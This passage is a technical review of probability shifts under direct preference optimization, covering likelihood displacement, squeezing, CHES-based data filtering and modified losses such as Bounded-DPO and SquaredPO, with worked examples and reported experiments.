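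Yan and colleagues infer that the probability of the rejected response drops close to zero early in training, after which the loss has little control over the chosen response. The probability of the chosen response then tends to fall too, because the two responses share many tokens and patterns. The probability that both lose goes to responses outside the data, and they think it is spread among them at random. They explain the advantage of on-policy pairs in the same way. A rejected response that the model wrote itself starts with a higher probability, so it takes longer to get close to zero.

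### A simulation with ten responses

To test the argument, they trained a small neural network that receives one of 4 prompts and assigns probabilities to 10 responses. Four of the responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the data. They represented on-policy responses with a starting probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones with 0.02. They ran all four combinations: both the chosen and rejected responses on-policy, only the rejected one, only the chosen one, and neither.

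Over 2,000 passes through the data, the chosen responses became more likely and then less likely, while the unseen responses gained probability. These effects were relatively mild when both responses were on-policy. In that case, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and the unseen responses gained little.

However, the comparison is confounded because the runs differ both in where the pairs come from and in how much probability the unseen responses have before training. The ten probabilities have to sum to 1, so if all eight covered responses start at 0.12, the two unseen ones share only 0.04. If all eight start at 0.02, the unseen ones share 0.84, and in the mixed combinations they share 0.44.

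Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation exaggerates the effect, because developers usually train a language model on each pair only once or a few times. But they argue that each toy response is better thought of as a token, and tokens recur many times in real training.

### The same gradient in log-probabilities

The imbalance between the slopes depends on measuring them against probabilities. Against log-probabilities they are

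$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log\pi_c} = -k, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log\pi_r} = k$$

which are equal and opposite, however small the rejected probability gets. The two descriptions are both correct. An increase of 0.01 in log-probability adds about 0.004 to a probability of 0.4 but only 0.00004 to a probability of 0.004. The loss is 100 times as sensitive to the smaller probability, but that probability also moves 100 times less, and the two factors cancel.

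Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters, which act on its logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Logits are much closer to log-probabilities than to probabilities, so the balanced version is the better guide to what training does. The appendix to *3D-Properties* largely supports this, since it derives the slopes with respect to the logits of single tokens and finds that the chosen and rejected responses produce slopes of similar size. Yan and colleagues maintain that the imbalance still matters once its effects accumulate over a whole response, but they don't derive this.

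They also plot the slopes during training, in both the simulation and a Baichuan2 language model, and the rejected slope grows much faster. But these slopes are taken with respect to probabilities, so the magnitude of the rejected slope divided by that of the chosen slope is always $\pi_c/\pi_r$. The plots would therefore look like this whenever the rejected response became much less likely than the chosen one.

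The paper's explanation of why reward models don't show the 3D-properties has a similar problem. It relies on the fact that a reward model's loss has gradients of equal size with respect to the chosen and rejected scores, but the same is true of DPO's loss with respect to its own scores, the implicit rewards. The difference is that a reward model's scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering one score doesn't force others up.

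The loss steers the chosen response less and less because $k$ shrinks, but $k$ shrinks equally for both responses, and slowly. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, $k$ falls only from 0.05 to about 0.009 by the time the chosen response is ten billion times as likely as the rejected one. The scores and log-probabilities that Yan and colleagues measured in trained language models are separate evidence, which the shrinking of $k$ does not affect.

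### One update without shared parameters

A simpler model isolates the effect of the loss by giving each response to a prompt its own logit, which training can change without affecting any other. A gradient step then raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows the effect of raising the chosen logit by 0.5 and lowering the rejected logit by 0.5, using the starting probabilities from the simulation but with only one chosen and one rejected response.

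| Source of the pair | Chosen | Rejected | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on-policy | 0.12 → 0.192 | 0.12 → 0.071 | 0.76 → 0.737 |
| Only rejected on-policy | 0.02 → 0.034 | 0.12 → 0.075 | 0.86 → 0.891 |
| Only chosen on-policy | 0.12 → 0.185 | 0.02 → 0.011 | 0.86 → 0.804 |
| Neither on-policy | 0.02 → 0.033 | 0.02 → 0.012 | 0.96 → 0.955 |

The chosen response gains probability in every row because its logit is the only one that rises. The unseen responses gain in only one row, where the rejected response starts out six times as likely as the chosen one. In that row, the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one gains, and the difference goes to the unseen responses. For an update of this size, that happens only if the rejected response starts out more than about 1.65 times as likely as the chosen one.

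The logits of the unseen responses don't change, so their probabilities all grow or shrink by the same factor. In the second row that factor is about 1.035, so a response with a probability of 0.5 gains about 0.018 and one with a probability of 0.001 gains about 0.000035. Each unseen response therefore gains or loses probability in proportion to what it already had.

Dispersion is also temporary here. If training on the second pair continues, the total probability of the unseen responses peaks at about 0.898, when the chosen and rejected responses are equally likely at about 0.051 each. After that, the probability of the chosen response rises and that of every other response falls.

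The same calculation applies to the student's three possible replies, where policies A and B both made the polite reply nine times as likely as the rude one. If each reply had its own logit, gradient descent would reach that ratio with probabilities of about 0.78 for the polite reply, 0.09 for the rude one and 0.13 for the unseen one. The unseen reply would lose probability, and training would not come close to policy B.

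The row in which unseen responses gain probability also counts against the idea that on-policy rejected responses prevent dispersion. In this model, pairing a likely rejected response with an unlikely chosen one causes dispersion. Developers create such pairs when they use a textbook solution as the chosen response and the language model's own wrong answer as the rejected one, which Yan and colleagues describe as common in mathematics.

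If each response has its own logit, a response that wins every comparison can't become less likely. Likelihood displacement can happen only when parameters affect several responses at once, as nearly all parameters in a language model do. Yan and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the chosen response becomes less likely because it shares tokens with the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2025) links displacement to how similarly the model represents the two responses.

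### Updating on one pair and on many

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared a step on a single pair with a step on a whole batch. They first derived that a step raises a response's probability if the response won more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response won fewer. For example, a response that wins 70% of the time would lose probability if the policy predicted 80%. For a given gap between the two rates, the change is larger for responses that appear more often in the data.

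The rule that the probability of a response outside the data doesn't change can't be exactly right, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the chosen and rejected responses rarely gain and lose equal amounts. The proof assumes that training can change the implicit reward of each response independently. The rule therefore describes the separate logits above well, since the logits of unseen responses stay fixed even though their probabilities change.

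The experiment used 64 prompts, with chosen and rejected responses from GPT-4o. It also included two responses per prompt that were not in the training pairs. One was an independent GPT-4o answer, which people edited to differ from the pair in meaning and style. The other was a near-copy of the chosen response, with synonyms and small wording changes.

After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probability of the independent answer barely changed, but that of the near-copy rose noticeably. After one step on all the pairs together, many chosen responses became less likely. Each pair had made its own chosen response more likely when used alone, so the decreases must come from combining the updates. Kim, Bai and colleagues attribute them to similarity in meaning, which causes the update for one pair to affect responses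 in another.

The result fits the conclusion that displacement needs shared parameters, but it doesn't establish that the effect depends on meaning. The batch step summed the gradients from all the pairs, which made it larger, and a large step can overshoot. Style is another possible cause. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured how much training on one response changes the probability of another, and found that a model treats all ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, however different their meanings. Testing a batch with unrelated prompts, or with responses from many writers, would help distinguish these explanations.

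Kim, Bai and colleagues then removed such interference to study the quality of the responses. They replaced the language model with a bell curve whose centre depends on the prompt. Each response is a single number, and its reward is higher the closer it is to a target. Pairs that include the best of several samples can produce larger gradients than pairs of ordinary samples, especially when the policy is far from the target. In a simulation, the policy approached the target faster with the best of eight samples than with the best of two or with ordinary sampling.

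A bell curve moves as a whole, so shifting it towards good responses in the data also raises the probability of nearby good responses that aren't in any preference pair. Sharing parameters helps here because the model's form matches the problem. In a language model, shared parameters can spread an update to responses where it does harm.

### The squeezing effect

To find where the missing probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many possible responses, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and random words. During off-policy DPO, the chosen response eventually became less likely, and so did almost all the other responses they tracked.

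They explain this with what they call the squeezing effect, which comes from the softmax. Suppose training pushes down one output with probability $p_r$, by a step of size $\eta$ on the logits. The logit of that output falls by $\eta(1-p_r)$, and the logit of every other output rises by $\eta$ times its own probability. The likeliest output gets the largest rise. For example, with four possible next tokens and $\eta = 1$:

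| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Token D had a probability of only 0.01, but pushing it down raised A's probability by 0.10, nearly all of which came from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely token, made all the others more likely.

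Ren and Sutherland proved that when training pushes down one output, its probability always falls and that of the most likely other output always rises. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on the starting distribution. Their probabilities all rise equally if it is flat, but all fall if one output already has nearly all the probability.

Squeezing is worse when the rejected response is already improbable, because training still pushes hard on the logits even though there is almost no probability left to remove. In a simulation with 50 outputs, pushing down the most confident one moved its probability to the next most confident ones and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down an output with a probability of about 10<sup>−5</sup> sharply raised the probability of the top output and lowered that of all the others, including some fairly likely ones.

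Off-policy rejected responses often contain improbable tokens because another model or a person wrote them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later account of the same framework, says that responses the model sampled itself tend to lie where it already assigns high probability, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) identifies the same danger in models that process images and text. Squeezing occurs in these models when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO often does not weaken the push on the rejected response enough. The slow decline of $k$ is one reason to expect this.

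### When the chosen response cancels the squeeze

The calculation for the squeezing effect leaves out the chosen response. Pulling up the chosen response lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, which exactly offsets the rises from pushing down the rejected response. This is why the unseen logits didn't move in the example with separate logits. Ren and Sutherland note that the two pressures cancel when they act in the same context, and argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar.

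Both situations occur within a single preference pair. Suppose the polite reply to the professor begins "I am sorry" and the rude one "I was busy". The model predicts the second word of each reply from the same text, the prompt plus "I", so the two pressures act on the same prediction and cancel. From the third word on, the model predicts what follows "I am" in one reply and "I was" in the other. The prediction after "I was" now gets only the downward push, apart from any indirect effect of training on the polite reply. The size of that effect in a large network has to be measured, and Ren and Sutherland leave the detailed interaction to future work.

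Their measurements fit the prediction. At each position in the chosen response, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the log-probabilities of the other responses fell. The model was therefore putting much more probability on its top choices, although these tokens don't necessarily form a reply it would write, because each was predicted from the chosen response up to that point. Longer SFT before DPO, which makes the starting distribution more peaked, made the other responses decline faster.

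They also tested whether the low probability of the rejected responses was the cause. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected responses were no longer improbable. They then ran the same DPO training on this model as on an ordinary SFT model. Probability concentrated less on the top tokens than in the ordinary model, and the probability of the other responses fell more slowly.

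The model also gave better answers after DPO. Before DPO it was slightly worse than the ordinary SFT model, winning about 47% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku as judge. After four epochs of DPO it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 60% with Claude. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because both runs used the same preference pairs. But the extra fine-tuning also exposed the model to twice as many responses, which may have helped in ways unrelated to squeezing.

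### Squeezing and dispersion

The dispersion and squeezing accounts are compatible, because dispersion doesn't require probability to spread evenly. With off-policy pairs, the model's most likely output is usually in neither response, so squeezing is a form of dispersion in which probability concentrates on that output. The total probability of unseen responses rises even though nearly all of them become less likely, as the rephrasings and other answers did in Ren and Sutherland's measurements.

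The accounts differ on whether the probability scatters at random, and the squeezing account has better support. Yan and colleagues' simulation has only two unseen responses, too few to settle the question. Even in the example with separate logits, likely responses gain more probability than unlikely ones, although the proportions between them stay the same. Under squeezing, those proportions also shift towards the likely responses.

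*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing. It traces the effect to updates against rejected responses, which make the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The two terms are better kept separate, because likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability, whereas squeezing moves probability to the model's most likely output. If that output is the chosen response, squeezing raises its probability.

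Whether squeezing does harm depends on which outputs the model already gave high probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that it contributes to the repetitive text some models produce after DPO, since a model that puts too much probability on its top tokens easily falls into loops. But the push against rejected responses may have benefits outside the data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's update into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones, and checks whether each moves the model towards a set of target endpoints. On out-of-distribution endpoints, the push against rejected responses is counterproductive early in training but helps shape the outcome later. The paper suggests this may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

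On-policy training, which samples the rejected responses from the model itself, should weaken the squeezing effect within a round. But Ren and Sutherland warn that iterative DPO could make any remaining squeezing worse, because each round draws its new pairs from a model that has become more confident in the responses to which it already gave high probability.

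## Measured probability shifts in language models, and attempts to prevent them

The simplest way to look for dispersion in a trained model is to add up its probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses and see whether the total falls. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They trained it with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, and the total gradually declined.

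The other responses must have gained the probability that the pair lost. Cho and colleagues infer that irrelevant responses became more likely, but they didn't track any response outside the pair. The polite reply to the professor might lose probability to the same reply with "I apologise" in place of "I am sorry". The pair's total probability would then fall just as it would if the model had started to write gibberish.

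The amounts of probability involved are also tiny. The polite and rude replies started with log-probabilities of −40 and −38, a combined probability of about 4 in 10<sup>17</sup>. Even if training removed all of it, the other responses would gain only that much. Nearly every change in what a model writes therefore comes from probability moving among responses outside the pair, which doesn't change their total.

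The total probability of the two responses can fall even when training goes as intended, because the likelier response makes up most of it. When the polite reply's log probability rises to −39 and the rude one's falls to −42, the total drops to about a third of its starting value, although the polite reply has become 2.7 times as likely. The total is therefore a poor measure on its own, though this doesn't explain the result for Qwen, where the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely.

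The KL divergence from the reference model is a better indicator of the size of the change. It reached 372 in this experiment, and when asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model repeated one line of algebra over and over. But the experiment was a stress test, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times those in the paper's main experiments.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO lowered the average log-probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to both the chosen and the rejected responses in a held-out test set. The chosen responses in that set are good answers that the model never trained on, so DPO had also made good answers outside the training data less likely. Ren and Sutherland saw a similar decline in the rephrasings they tracked, so the lost probability doesn't necessarily go to close paraphrases.

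### Log-probabilities by source of the pair

Measurements by Yan and colleagues suggest that off-policy data is not the main cause of these shifts, because the chosen response did not lose the most probability when the pairs came from sources other than the model being trained. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on 5,826 pairs of solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For the on-policy responses, they sampled eight solutions per problem and had GPT-4 pick the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model.

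The table gives the average log-probability per token before and after one pass of DPO.

| Model | Source of the pair | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Both on-policy | −0.918 → −0.968 | −0.939 → −0.998 |
| 13B | Only rejected on-policy | −1.678 → −1.627 | −0.924 → −1.229 |
| 13B | Only chosen on-policy | −0.946 → −0.879 | −1.711 → −1.885 |
| 13B | Neither on-policy | −1.747 → −1.662 | −1.711 → −1.827 |
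| 33B | Both on-policy | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| 33B | Only rejected on-policy | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| 33B | Only chosen on-policy | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| 33B | Neither on-policy | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

The chosen response lost probability only when both responses were on-policy, and gained in all six cases with off-policy data. Yan and colleagues emphasize the results for rejected responses, among which the on-policy ones lost the least probability, as their theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that the chosen response eventually loses probability along with the rejected one, and that off-policy data make this worse. The results for chosen responses don't fit that.

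Small per-token changes compound over a whole solution. If the log-probability falls by 0.05 per token, a 300-token solution becomes about three million times less likely. The same calculation for the 33B model makes the solution roughly half as likely, which is a very small change by comparison.

The 33B result is also the only clearly on-policy one. Yan and colleagues trained the 13B model on the 33B model's responses because the smaller model produced too few good solutions. They argue that the two models' outputs are similarly distributed because the models had the same training data. Their own measurements make this doubtful, since the 33B model gave its chosen solutions a log-probability of −0.360 per token and the 13B model gave the same solutions −0.918.

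This doesn't rule out dispersion with off-policy pairs, which include pairs where only the rejected response is on-policy and pairs where only the chosen one is. If the two responses are equally long and have the average values in the table, the pair's total probability falls in the first case and rises in the second, as in the simple model with separate logits.

### Shifts towards the opposite answer

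In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt with one-token answers so that they could see where the probability goes. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt picked at random. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

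| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
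| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" made "Yes" lose nearly all its probability, but the notable gains went to variants of "yes" that differ only in capitals or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call such harmless displacement benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to a much worse answer. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

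Earlier work attributed displacement to interference between training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because displacement also occurred when training used a single example with one-token responses, and in models that had skipped SFT.

This happens because a language model scores every token against the same vector. The network turns the text so far into this vector, the hidden embedding. Each token also has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two. Changing the hidden embedding therefore changes all the logits at once.

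An invented one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to move the hidden embedding in the positive direction. A move of 1 changes the logits by −2, −1 and +1. If the probabilities start at 0.1 for "Never", 0.8 for "No" and 0.1 for "Yes", they end at about 0.02, 0.51 and 0.47. "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8 times, as the loss requires, but the model also says "Yes" almost half the time.

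Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the rule is similar. Razin and colleagues proved that, for a token $z$ other than the chosen and rejected ones, the log-probability changes at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = a\,\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r\rangle + b$$

where $W$ is a token's unembedding, $a$ is positive, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every such token. The subtraction removes what the chosen and rejected tokens have in common. For "No" and "Never" that is most of their meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

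The proof assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, but a real network computes them all with shared parameters. The proof's predictions therefore needed testing on real data.

### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the unembeddings. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

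$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, in which case the theory predicts more displacement. The theorem's exact expression weights each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients were found to be mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1. Scoring a dataset takes one pass of the model over it, with no training.

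To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO separately on five subsets of 512 pairs, each taken from a different point in the ranking, from the lowest to the highest. In every model, the chosen responses lost more log-probability when the subset's scores were higher. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, gave similar results. Two other similarity measures, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

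Length accounts for some of this. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one, because a longer response adds more inner products and nearly all of them are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). The plain score therefore mixes similarity of content with difference in length, so Razin and colleagues normalized it for length before using it to filter data.

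### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried an ordinary safety task, training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most such requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The researchers trained on 85% of the prompts and held back the rest.

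On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. No preference pair favoured a compliant response over a refusal, and the training included nothing intended to keep the models helpful.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs causes the same problem as the "No" and "Never" example, but with full-length responses. It lowers the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, and both lose probability to answers that comply. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had with the whole dataset.

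Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Most of those pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell. Such severe filtering also removes most of the training, which might alone protect a model, but less training would not explain why refusals increased.

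This is much stronger evidence about unseen responses than a falling total, since the judge assessed the models' actual outputs and found that they had become worse. This decline occurred with on-policy data. When the models trained instead on human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not collapse. The Baichuan measurements show the same contrast. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, and the similarity between the responses in a pair seems to matter more for displacement than their source.

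The size of the drop depends heavily on the training settings. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* repeated the setup with Gemma-2B-IT for one epoch. DPO lowered the refusal rate only from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training prompts and from 72.3% to 70.8% on the held-out ones. All the held-out rates in that paper are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that there were 65 test prompts and that the held-out drop came from one of them. Removing half the pairs, chosen by CHES score, raised the rates to 84.6% and 78.5%.

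Filtering also discards any useful information the similar pairs could have provided. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep these pairs but don't apply the DPO loss to them. Their method makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. A change that makes both responses less likely would fail the check. They report higher length-controlled win rates than existing direct methods on several model families.

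### Losses that protect the chosen response

Changing the loss function to stop chosen responses from losing probability tests whether that drop makes a model worse outside its data. If the drop is the cause, preventing it should make the model better. The table below shows how four such changes work on the polite and rude replies. Both outcomes have the same DPO margin, but in the last column the polite reply has become twenty times less likely. $\beta$ is 0.1 except where the table gives another value.

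| Loss | Changed term | Polite −39, rude −42 | Polite −43, rude −46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Separate betas | $\beta$ of 0.08 for the rejected response | 0.505 | 0.538 |
| Added SFT term | Adds $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c)$, with $\alpha = 1$ | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| DPO-Positive | Subtracts $\lambda\max(0, -\hat r(y_c))$ from the margin, with $\lambda = 5$ | 0.474 | 1.313 |
| Bounded-DPO | Replaces $\pi_\theta(y_r)$ with $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_r) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.613 | 0.815 |

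**Separate betas.** Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response to weaken the push against it. With the 33B model and the values in the table, GPT-4 gave full marks to 30.1% of solutions to held-out MATH problems, compared with 29.9% for DPO. On SuperCLUE-Math, a set of 1,072 problems used only for testing, the figures were 81.2% and 80.2%. That one-point gap is about eleven problems and could easily be chance. Yan and colleagues report task scores but no log-probabilities, so their results don't show whether a smaller shift led to the better scores.

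When they trained a model to write Chinese poems with strict rules of form, quality improved as they lowered the second $\beta$ to about 0.08, then declined as they lowered it further. They suspect that below that value DPO behaves like SFT on the chosen responses and generalizes less well.

Yang and colleagues make the same change by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number below 1, and they did measure the probabilities. Chosen responses in the test set were more likely than after DPO, but the model was slightly less accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses. In their analysis of a single update, weakening the push against the rejected response helps the chosen one only if the two responses' gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that lowering one response's probability also lowers the other's. This was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs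 for Llama 3 8B after SFT. For the other pairs, the push against the rejected response makes the chosen one more likely, so weakening it reduces that benefit. The method beat DPO on MT-Bench, which is separate from the training data.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is the most direct remedy, since it rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, but the term can also dominate training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen response's log-probability has magnitude $k + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the SFT term and $k$ is DPO's contribution, which never exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the SFT term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO does, and its share grows as $k$ shrinks.

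In the 100-pass stress test, Cho and colleagues found that the term stopped displacement completely, with the chosen responses approaching a probability of 1 and the rejected ones approaching 0. But the KL divergence reached 347, close to DPO's 372, and the model answered X² + 3 = 12 with an endless string of fractions. Displacement can't have caused these problems, since it didn't occur in this test. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which used far less aggressive training, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering did.

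The penalty in **DPO-Positive** applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, so the first column of the example is unchanged. In the stress test, chosen responses became more likely and the KL divergence was 240. But the penalty does not apply to unseen responses. In a simulation by Cho and colleagues with four prompts and four responses to each, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response near its starting probability while the rejected one fell towards zero, so some unseen responses became more likely.

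**Bounded-DPO**, Cho and colleagues' own method, limits how much the model can gain from suppressing the rejected response. Even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero, half of its reference probability remains in the formula, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, suppressing it can increase the margin by at most 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. They proved that with a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises. The proof doesn't extend to a dataset of many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises. In the stress test, the chosen responses became more likely, the pair's total probability stayed high, and the KL divergence was the lowest of the four, at 177.

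To measure task scores, Cho and colleagues trained separate models under ordinary settings. They trained some on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. They trained others on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | KL in stress test (0.5B) | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
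|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 347 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 177 | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

For the small model, the lower a method's KL divergence, the higher its IFEval score. This doesn't hold for the 7B model, where DPO-Positive scores below plain DPO, or on GSM8K, where DPO with the SFT term scores below plain DPO. The gaps are small, and each figure comes from a single run. Bounded-DPO scores highest throughout, but the losses that stop displacement are not consistently better than plain DPO, which doesn't stop it. Closeness to the reference model predicts the scores at least as well as whether the loss keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

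### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences. With $t_y$ standing for a response's probability under the policy divided by that under the reference model, they have the form

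$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y)$$

The KL divergence has $f(t) = t\log t$. If $f$ meets a condition on its slope near zero, the steps that lead to DPO lead to a similar loss, with the derivative of $f$ in place of the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_c) - \beta f'(t_r)\big)$$

They then proved that the same loss follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. As in the coverage results, the policy can then move probability to unseen responses without penalty. The penalty on a response in the data is smallest where $f$ is smallest, which for $t\log t$ is at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the best policy therefore cuts the probability of every response in the data, including the chosen one, to 37% of its starting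 value or less.

The remedy is a function $f$ whose lowest point is at 1 or above. SquaredPO uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. Its derivative is $(\log t)/t$, so the push to raise a chosen response's probability gets stronger as that probability falls. The paper describes the condition on $f$ as necessary for preventing displacement but does not claim that it is sufficient.

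To test it, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Chosen responses still lost probability with SquaredPO, but much less than with DPO, and the extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. With a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO, so DPO does not always cause such a persistent decline.

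The summaries also kept their quality better. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's summaries of held-out posts to the starting model's.

| | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |

After one epoch of DPO, many chosen responses had already become much less probable, yet the model's summaries were no worse than those from SquaredPO. The harm to summary quality appeared only with more training, so displacement can occur before the output suffers.

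SquaredPO's figures also stay within about a point of 50%, which suggests that it barely changed the quality of the model's summaries. It may avoid damage partly because its updates become very small so early. According to SquaredPO's formula, with $\beta$ at 0.01, as in these runs, and the chosen response unchanged, a fall of 5 in the rejected response's log-probability widens the margin by 7.4 and leaves almost no loss to reduce. DPO would need a fall of more than 700 to widen its margin as much. Pipano and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for both losses. A comparison with DPO at a much larger $\beta$, or with fewer updates, would help to separate this effect from any benefit of the new divergence.

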